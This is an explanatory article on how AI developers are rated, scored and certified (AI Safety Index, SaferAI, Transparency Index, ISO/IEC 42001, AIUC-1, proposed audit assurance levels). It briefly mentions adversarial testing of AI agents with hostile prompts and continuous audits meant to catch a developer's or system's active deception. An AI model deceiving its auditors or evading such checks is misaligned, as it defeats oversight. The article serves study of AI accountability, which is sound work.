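# Safety Ratings and Certification Tiers for AI Developers

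## What a safety rating or certificate of an AI developer is

A safety rating or certificate of an AI developer is an outside body's published judgement of how well the company guards against the harm its AI models could cause. "Developers" here means companies that train AI models, mostly the few that train the most capable general-purpose ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The rating and certification schemes are recent. In October 2023, an academic team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, appeared in December 2023, and companies can be certified against it. Later additions include letter grades, percentage scores, a certificate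 for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and a proposed scale of audit levels.

### Why outsiders want a verdict

A developer knows which safety tests it ran before a release and which it skipped, who could have stopped the release, and how well it protects the files that hold a trained model. Buyers, insurers, officials and the public mostly do not know these things, a gap economists call information asymmetry. More openness narrows the gap but does not close it, because some secrecy is legitimate and some dangerous systems may never leave the company that built them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes deep inspections of the leading developers, notes that companies already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, because those details could help an attacker.

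The gap does damage even when nobody lies. Suppose that proper safeguards cost a developer 10 per customer, and that customers would pay 15 more for a model that has them. Half the developers have such safeguards, but customers can't tell which half, so they offer every developer a premium of 7.5, the average of 15 and nothing. Careful developers then lose 2.5 on each sale, while careless ones keep the full 7.5. Careful developers cut back on safeguards, customers lower the premium, and the market ends up without safeguards that customers wanted and developers could have sold at a profit. This is adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI because less cautious developers can make similar safety claims for less money. A verdict that distinguished the two kinds of developer would let the careful ones charge the full 15.

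The example makes ratings look more effective than they may be elsewhere, because the customer wants the safeguards for its own protection. If the harm would fall on strangers, as when a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, a perfectly informed customer may still pay nothing extra for safeguards. A rating or certificate then has to influence the developer through officials, insurers or the developer's reputation. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that grades developers twice a year, wants to make safety practices visible and comparable so that developers feel reputational pressure to meet higher standards.

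### Ratings, certificates, badges, tiers, audits and accreditation

A rating is a graded judgement of a developer's safety practices, given as a letter, a score or a number of stars. A developer can be rated without asking for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine developers, including four that never returned its questionnaire. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, gives percentage scores to safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models.

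A certificate is a statement by an outside body, the certifier, that a developer or one of its products meets a named standard. The holder usually requests and pays for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, hold certificates to ISO/IEC 42001. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis explains that such a certificate confirms that the company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. Readers mix up ratings and certificates, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business buyers that the index's grades do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

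A badge is a mark that a holder displays to show that it has a certificate or rating. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, keeps a public register of companies' security credentials. Companies on the register can add a "Trustmark" to their entry if they hold a certificate to AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The certificate is based on an audit with a defined scope, but a badge is usually too small to show that scope.

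Tiers are ordered classes into which a scheme sorts those it covers. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed six tiers for safety frameworks, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). A framework's tier depends on how far it satisfies the rubric's criteria, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort behind it matches the stakes. An ordinary certificate is in effect a two-tier scheme, since a company either holds it or does not.

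An audit may lead to any of these verdicts. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. They distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or company. In one of their examples, an auditor reruns a developer's internal tests of what a model can do, then confirms that the developer followed its own rule for approving the release. Every audit also has an assurance level, which is how confident the auditor is in its findings. An auditor can be very sure that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a high assurance level does not mean the findings are good. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for AI, AAL-1 to AAL-4.

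Accreditation is a check on whether a certifier or auditor is itself competent and independent. The bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001 only write the standard, and private certifiers do the inspections. In January 2026, the UK Accreditation Service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. For AIUC-1, AIUC both owns the standard and accredits the auditors who apply it. The audit firm Sensiba, for instance, has announced a provisional accreditation. BSI also offers the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, where testers try to make an agent misbehave.

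### Five questions that describe any scheme

The meaning of a safety rating or certificate depends largely on what is assessed, what evidence is used, what standard is applied, who pays for the assessment and when the result expires. The table lists these five facts for six schemes.

| Scheme | Thing under judgement | Evidence | Yardstick | Payer | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | The company, across six areas of practice | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports, voluntary survey | Absolute grading scale | The institute runs it; reviewers volunteer | New edition twice a year |
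| SaferAI's framework scores, Stelling and colleagues | The written safety framework | The text of the framework | Absolute: 65 weighted criteria | SaferAI runs it; developers do not commission it | No set date; each score fits one version of the text |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | What the company discloses | Company-written reports, or information the team gathers | Absolute: 100 indicators | Academics run it; developers do not commission it | New edition each year |
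| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system for AI, often for part of its business | An outside auditor's examination | Absolute: the standard's requirements | The company seeking the certificate | Fixed term; renewal takes a new audit |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Code, configuration, logs, adversarial tests | Absolute: the standard's requirements | The company seeking the certificate | 12 months, with tests at least every three |
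| AI Assurance Levels (proposed), Brundage and colleagues | One system at the lowest level, the whole company at the highest | Non-public access that widens with each level | The company's own claims and policies, regulations, best practice | Unsettled | When the assumptions behind the findings stop holding |

A safety rating or certificate may cover a whole company or only part of what it does, such as a policy or a product. Meta scores slightly above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment of their frameworks but below it in the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues see no contradiction, because SaferAI assesses a policy and the Index assesses a company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a verdict on a part as a verdict on the whole. They describe a developer whose public service is well defended but whose trained model is stored on a poorly guarded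 internal system. An auditor who tests only the public service will give it a good report, yet a thief who copies the model can run it without those defences. Product certificates have a related weakness when the product runs on another company's model. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of the company that built the product is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

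A developer has access to the evidence a rating needs but also has a stake in the result, while outsiders tend to be disinterested but see little of that evidence. The AI Safety Index is an outside assessment, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to take official reports as truthful. For example, it cannot grade what developers spend on protecting their models from theft, because they seldom publish it. AIUC-1 involves more access, but only to the agent being certified. According to Sensiba, which sells these audits, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's live code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts before a certificate is issued. The Assurance Levels start with a few weeks of testing through the developer's interface, plus some internal information, and would end with continuous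 checks designed to catch active deception, though the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

A rating or certificate can be based on an absolute standard or on a comparison with peers. A comparison always puts some developer first, even if all of them are poor, whereas every developer can fail, or pass, an absolute standard. All six schemes in the table rely on absolute standards, so readers still need to know how strict each standard is and who set it. SaferAI borrowed its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and calls the result aspirational. It also reports one relative figure, the score a developer would get by copying the best practice any rival has already adopted on each criterion. If an auditor checks only a developer's own claims, a developer that claims very little passes easily. That is presumably one reason why the Assurance Levels also include checks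 against regulations and industry practice.

Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being examined pays the examiner, which gives the examiner a motive to keep the company happy. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 both work this way. Brundage and colleagues treat payment by the audited company as a risk and call for urgent work on alternatives. Examiners can also have other ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, one of the twelve companies it then scored, and Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Both teams disclosed the connection, which lets readers allow for the conflict but does not remove it. The Index team adds that it had settled all scores before Klyman's move.

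An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from a company in the industry. Ratings seldom have an expiry date, so a grade can circulate long after its evidence is out of date. SaferAI's published scores for Anthropic are based on a framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Findings about software go out of date faster than findings about policy. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

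### What makes a verdict credible

The word "credible" covers three properties, and a verdict can have some without the others. A verdict is accurate if what it states about the developer is true. It separates developers if it distinguishes those with better safety practices from those with worse ones. The third property is that readers have some reason to believe the verdict is accurate and separates developers, such as published evidence, an examiner with no stake in the result, or a penalty for examiners who get it wrong.

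Suppose ten developers sell similar models. Five test them thoroughly before release and five barely test them. A certifier awards a badge to any developer that has put a named executive in charge of AI risk. All ten have done so, and anyone can look up the names. Every badge is accurate, and readers have good reason to think so, but they can't use the badge to tell which developers test thoroughly.

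Now suppose the certifier grades the testing itself but is too generous, giving an A to thorough testers who deserve a B and a C to poor testers who deserve a D. Every grade is wrong, but the grades still separate the two groups perfectly. That is enough for a buyer who only wants the better half of the market, but not for an insurer who needs to know whether a company with a C is good enough to cover. Finally, suppose an anonymous writer with friends in all ten companies posts a correct list of the five thorough testers without giving evidence. The list also separates the two groups, but readers have no grounds to rely on it.

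Real schemes mix these properties less neatly. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of their scores, so readers can check whether a score fits the text. This is a strong reason to believe a verdict on a document, but a weaker reason to believe anything about the company. They acknowledge that a developer with strong internal practices and a thin framework may score too low, and that one with a detailed framework and poor follow-through may score too high. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's abilities and risks, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results.

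Whether a verdict is accurate, then, depends on what the reader takes it to mean. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. Bologa's account of ISO/IEC 42001 gives an example. The certificate is evidence that an auditor examined how Anthropic manages AI and found that it met the standard. It does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude, Anthropic's model, so a buyer who thinks it does is mistaken even though the certificate is accurate.

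## Letter grades and scores awarded by outside researchers

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's framework scores and the Foundation Model Transparency Index all cover developers that neither requested nor paid for a rating. The three ratings differ in how much they rely on individual reviewers' judgement.

### How a panel arrives at a letter grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, and sorts them into six domains. Information sharing has ten indicators, current harms nine, and risk assessment six. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety have four each. Existential safety covers a company's plans for AI that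 people might lose control of.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven AI researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then read it and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, with a short written justification.

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. For risk assessment, one reviewer might base most of a company's grade on outside testing, while another gives all six indicators equal weight. The Future of Life Institute averages the grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

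### What the cut-offs do to the scores

The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, a B 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. The published letters are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value it has reached. Anthropic scored 2.66, which is 0.04 short of a B-, so it got a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+, so it got a C. Google DeepMind scored 2.01 and also got a C.

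The table sets the published letters beside those that the companies would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Published letter | Nearest letter | Letter, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D |
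| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded |

With ordinary rounding, six of the nine letter grades would be one step higher and only Mistral would fail. This would undo one of the edition's main findings, that inadequate safety is a global problem, which was based on the failure of one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

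OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 of a point. If all seven reviewers graded it in all six domains and every grade counted equally, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step would have closed the gap. The summer scorecard gives only letter grades for December 2025, when OpenAI received a C+. Under the same rule, that means a score of at least 2.3 and less than 2.7, so OpenAI has since lost between 0.02 and 0.42 of a point. The scorecard marks it with the same downward arrow as DeepSeek, which lost at least 0.53.

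Press coverage can blur the differences further. In December 2025, the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for "some of the worst grades possible". All three had a D, but Alibaba Cloud had a lower grade, a D-.

### Whether the grades have inflated

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024, covering six companies. Further editions came out in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, and the July 2026 edition, titled Summer 2026, is the newest one that the institute lists. In the July 2025 edition, which a Chinese document site carries as *AI安全指数* ("AI Safety Index"), Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. OpenAI rose to a C+ in December 2025 but returned to a C in July 2026, when Anthropic again received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C.

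Rating inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality, but the institute's grades have risen little since July 2025. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, four received a lower letter grade, three kept the same one and only Meta improved. The institute also has no commercial reason to grade generously, since no developer pays it for a grade.

Grades could stay flat even if the grading standard changed. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33 indicators, four fewer than now, and reviewers who set their own weights can become stricter or more lenient without anyone noticing. Flat grades could then hide real progress if the panel became stricter, or a decline if it became more lenient. There is some reason to wonder about leniency, because the reviewers criticised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weakening their pledges to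 pause development, yet neither company's letter grade changed. The institute could test for a shift in the standard by having the panel grade an old file among the new ones, with names and dates removed.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI leaves its reviewers much less room for judgment. In the study published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write them. They used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether a framework states the most risk the company will accept, which it could express as economic damage from cyberattacks or as deaths from a biological weapon.

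A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A 0 means the text never mentions the criterion, 50% means it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it fully satisfies the criterion. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three parts and a second scored governance. Two others then checked that the team had treated all companies alike.

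The team weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are, and the four parts count equally. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which averages to 34%, the highest overall score. OpenAI followed with 33%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These percentages would be very poor exam marks, but even a company that matched its best rival on every criterion would score only 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues call this figure the "peer ceiling". It is evidence that each promise it counts is possible, because some company has already made that promise in writing. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all, since each company may have chosen the promises that were least burdensome for it.

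The ceiling also differs a lot between the parts. The ceiling for governance is 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. For instance, Anthropic's framework describes a dedicated risk executive in detail, while a typical framework doesn't mention one. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, so none has a good example to copy there.

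SaferAI's scores cannot yet be compared over time because its method has changed. Its first assessment, in 2024, covered all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. The team later dropped the papers and model reports because large companies publish more than small ones, and because a paper may describe a one-off experiment rather than a lasting commitment. SaferAI intends to keep the new method fixed so that later scores will be comparable.

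### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which other products can run. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the amount of computing power behind their main model to their policy on whistleblowers, with one point for each yes. In the 2025 edition, two members of the Index's team scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

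The average score has gone up and then down again.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators | Who compiled the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | The Index team, from public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | Seven companies; the team for the other six |

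Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official summary, reports the 17-point fall in the average score under the heading "Companies score worse this year". Most of that fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions did score worse on average, but by only about 6 points, from about 55 to about 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five developers that left had averaged about 63.

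The 6-point average drop reflects more than changes in the companies' conduct. The team made several indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company no longer earns a point for a vague statement that its model can generate text, and must instead list the abilities it trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped writing their own reports, so the team had to search for the information itself. Mistral fell 37 points, while the other eight companies fell by about 2 points on average, with gains at IBM (31 points) and Writer (16) offsetting losses at most of the rest.

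The strongest evidence of changed conduct comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had once shared. Wan and colleagues looked for such cases among the nine unchanged indicators. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (units of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same fact about its newer model. Nine indicators out of 100 are too few to show how much openness has declined overall, but no change in method can explain these withdrawals.

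### Did scoring make developers more open?

The rise from 2023 to 2024 looks like better evidence that ratings change behaviour, because the indicators stayed the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that all eight developers included in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. But AI21 Labs gained 50 points while OpenAI gained 1, and three of the eight developers account for nearly three-quarters of the total gain. One of those three was Hugging Face, which the team scored together with one partner project in 2023 and with a different project and company in 2024.

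The team also changed how it gathered information. In 2023 it counted only what it could find in public. In 2024 it asked developers for reports, which could include facts they had never published. These new facts added 14.2 points to the average developer's 2024 score. Some of the remaining gain may be information that the team missed in 2023.

The Index caused some disclosures in a narrow sense. For example, AI21 Labs published its first model card for its main model, Jurassic-2, while the 2024 scoring was under way. This shows that a company may answer when researchers ask it directly, but not that a poor score in 2023 embarrassed any company into openness.

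One can separate the two effects by comparing developers that had been scored before with developers that had not. Bommasani and colleagues took this idea from Raji and Buolamwini's research on face recognition. A 2017 audit exposed three systems whose accuracy was uneven across demographic groups, and all three improved considerably within a year. Two systems new to the second audit had gaps as large as the first three once had, so being named seemed to matter. The Transparency Index shows no such pattern, since the six developers new to the 2024 edition averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the eight repeat developers.

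This comparison can't settle the matter either. The newcomers had volunteered, and they could read the 2023 results and prepare. Three of the six had released their main model's weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download, compared with three of the eight repeat developers, and developers that do this tend to score higher. The repeat group was selected too, because Cohere and Inflection, both scored in 2023, declined to take part again. Bommasani and colleagues claim only that the Index probably contributed to the improvement, alongside other pressures. That seems about right, and the later results don't support a stronger claim, since the scores of all six companies included in all three editions rose in 2024 and fell in 2025.

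### Why the raters disagree

Five companies appear in all three ratings from December 2025. The Transparency Index scores Google as a whole, and the other two score Google DeepMind.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% | 35 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | D | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | D | 16% | 14 |

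Anthropic ranks first or shares the top letter grade in each assessment. Among the ten possible pairs of the five companies, raters contradict each other on the order of three: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta and xAI.

Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records also disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon divided this disagreement into scope (what a rater includes), measurement (how it judges an item that other raters also include) and weights (how much each item counts towards the total). They found that measurement contributed most. Nobody has done the same calculation for AI developers, and five companies would be too few for it, but the same three causes are easy to recognise in their ratings.

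The ratings cover different subjects, which explains why Google scores higher than OpenAI in the Transparency Index but in none of the others. In the index, OpenAI scored 60% and Google 20% on the indicators about risks, and OpenAI scored 80% and Google 40% on those about safeguards built into the model. Google gained its lead on other indicators, for instance by disclosing more about how it acquires training data and how it releases models. Neither subject has much to do with what SaferAI measures. The ratings also treat military work differently. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", while the Transparency Index gives a company a point for naming its largest government contracts. SaferAI's criteria do not cover military work.

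Raters can judge the same company differently because they measure different things. The Transparency Index awards a point to a company that discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute also looks at how the company behaves. It considers Meta's policy reasonable, but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company. SaferAI's scores reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind for a similar reason. Both companies have frameworks, but Meta's sets out concrete scenarios of how a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

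The weight given to each category can change the order of companies with close scores. If SaferAI doubled the weight of risk identification, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by 33.0% to 32.6%. Doubling the weight of risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The Transparency Index weights every indicator equally, which gives more weight to topics with more indicators. It has 12 indicators on acquiring training data and five on risks, so a company gains more than twice as much from being fully open about how it acquires data as from being fully open about risks.

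The disagreement over Meta and xAI may be slight. Both had a D in the AI Safety Index, so less than 0.3 of a point separated them. By July 2026, Meta was well ahead.

Averaging the three ratings would produce a number without a clear meaning. IBM's 95 in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, reflects how much the company discloses and provides almost no evidence about whether its models are safer than Anthropic's. It is more useful for a buyer or official to choose the rating whose scope matches the decision and treat small gaps within it as ties.

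### Objections to unsolicited ratings

An obvious weakness of these grades is that they rely on what companies make public. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, and they are the bottom four in its ranking. Perhaps careless companies don't answer surveys, or perhaps companies get low grades because they don't answer. Results from the Transparency Index help separate these explanations. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and companies that left the work to the Index's team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on only the six indicators that the team could check without a company's help, such as whether the model's weights were available. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others scored 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports were therefore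 less open, but by a much smaller margin than the overall scores suggest, because some of the overall gap is a penalty for not taking part.

Raters reply that the penalty is partly deserved. Stelling and colleagues chose practices they think a company should document publicly, and they argue that detailed promises expose a company to liability because frameworks are supposed to make it accountable. This is a stronger defense of scoring a document than of grading a whole company.

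According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral had a different complaint, saying that the institute's framework does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey. The missing response explains the thin evidence but doesn't address Mistral's objection, which has some merit because a company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers. However, the objection doesn't explain all of Mistral's result. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so by the time of SaferAI's study. It also scored only 18 in the 2025 Transparency Index, where releasing a model's weights earns a point.

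Reviewer discretion is a more serious problem for the AI Safety Index than for the other two. If seven reviewers all gave a company a C+, the average would be 2.3. If three gave an A- and four gave a D+, the average would be almost the same, so readers could not tell whether the reviewers agreed. The institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone. Averaging does reduce the influence of one eccentric reviewer, and confidentiality presumably makes it easier to grade a powerful company harshly. Discretion also lets an expert mark down a company that satisfies a checklist but does the work badly. For example, Stelling and colleagues admit that a company could satisfy their criterion on danger thresholds while setting the thresholds too high to catch anything.

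The institute is also a campaigner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying in the press release that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". Some of the reviewers are advocates too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In its defence, the institute says that an independent panel awards the grades and that the reviewers are unpaid volunteers. However, the institute decides which domains the panel grades, and this affects the results.

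Existential safety is the clearest example of the institute's priorities affecting its grades. It is the domain closest to the institute's mission, and no company got more than a D+ in it. If the six domains count equally, leaving it out would raise Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but would not change the order of the top four companies. The institute's priorities therefore affect how low the leading companies' grades are more than which company ranks first. SaferAI also has a safety mission, so its agreement about Anthropic is only partly independent confirmation. The Transparency Index, which academics designed to measure something else, also puts Anthropic ahead of the other four.

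## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for managing AI

A developer seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses which part of its business the auditor will examine, unlike a developer rated by outside researchers. The result is pass or fail, and the certificate covers the developer's system for managing AI, not individual AI models.

### What the standard requires

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, so a developer of the most capable models and a bank with one customer-service chatbot face the same requirements.

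Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard. The company then writes criteria for which risks it will accept. Staff estimate how much each risk could harm the company, individuals and society and, where applicable, how likely it is. They compare the results with the criteria and rank the risks that need treatment.

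Risk treatment means choosing controls, which are measures that change a risk or keep it steady, such as a filter on dangerous requests. An annex to the standard provides a reference list of controls, and Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?* counts 38 of them. The company must compare its chosen controls with this list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies what it includes and excludes. A designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. The company may leave out a control that it judges unnecessary in its own risk assessment, so Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard mandates no specific AI controls.

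After that, the company has to monitor how the system performs, audit itself, report the results to its managers, and correct failures so that they don't recur. Throughout, it keeps records that an outside auditor can check.

### From the choice of scope to renewal

A company decides what its management system covers and writes this scope down. If the scope is a single division, the standard's term "organization" means only that division, and "top management" means the people who run it. A large company could therefore earn a certificate for an AI office assistant without involving its chief executive or the team that trains its models.

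Before the official audit, the company must complete an internal audit and a management review. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a guide from one of the large certifiers, also suggests a preliminary evaluation by the certifier so that the company can fix faults before the official process begins. A company that isn't ready can presumably delay or drop out privately, so the public sees mostly passes.

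Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, another guide for applicants, allows four months for preparation. In stage 1 of the audit, in month five, the auditor reviews the management system's documents and design and checks that its main parts are there, such as the statement of applicability and an assessment of the AI's impact on people. In stage 2, from month six to month eight, the auditor assesses the controls and business processes themselves. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first and second years. The company needs a recertification audit before the third year ends.

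Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had the audit in November 2025 with no findings. This means that the auditor reported no departures from the standard, not that the auditor found no risks in Amazon's AI.

A product can change substantially between audits. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, passed again in 2026 with zero findings. The technology site Neowin noted that Copilot had relied on OpenAI's models alone in 2025 and had since added Anthropic's Claude. Copilot could be certified to the same standard in both years because the auditor was examining how Microsoft manages its AI, including changes of this kind.

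Certifiers are careful about what they promise. EY CertifyPoint certifies Google to ISO 9001, a quality management standard that works in a similar way to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate carries a warning that the audit relies on samples and gives no assurance about the company's performance. The holder also may not use the certificate as a label on products.

### Who checks the certifier

An accreditation body oversees each private certifier. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* advertises that Schellman was the first certifier the board accredited for this standard. For Copilot, Microsoft (2025) used Mastermind, which the International Accreditation Service accredits. A buyer can check that a certificate exists, then look into the certifier and its accreditation body. Google,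 for instance, refers customers to IAF CertSearch, a public database.

In July 2025, ISO/IEC published more specific rules for certifiers in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006. The standard covers conflicts of interest, auditor competence, the length of audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. ISO (2025) describes these requirements as additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems. BSI explains that AI certification is a new market and that its auditors need their own competence criteria. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers when deciding whether to approve them.

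The best-known certificates are older than these rules. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, Google Cloud in December 2024, Anthropic in January 2025 and Microsoft, for Copilot, by March 2025. Their first auditors followed the general rules and any further requirements from the accreditation bodies. Those audits weren't necessarily unsound, and later surveillance audits may have applied the new requirements.

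Accreditation is the main check on the conflict of interest created when companies pay the certifiers that audit them, but neither the accreditation body nor the certifier is responsible for deciding how safe an AI model should be.

### Which developers hold a certificate, and for what

| Company | What the company lists as covered |
|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe |
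| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; separately, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; it lists the certificate among credentials for commercial products |
| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |

The certificates differ in what they cover. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers a family of models. Google lists products but doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models behind them. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* covers only Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Microsoft announced the Azure and Security Copilot certification separately.

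The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to determine. A help article from Anthropic lists the certificate for commercial products such as Claude for Work but sends users of consumer plans to a different article, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers those plans. Readers can check the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its trust site. Scope statements can be detailed. The one on the certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, lists groups of products and the outside model services behind them, such as Azure OpenAI.

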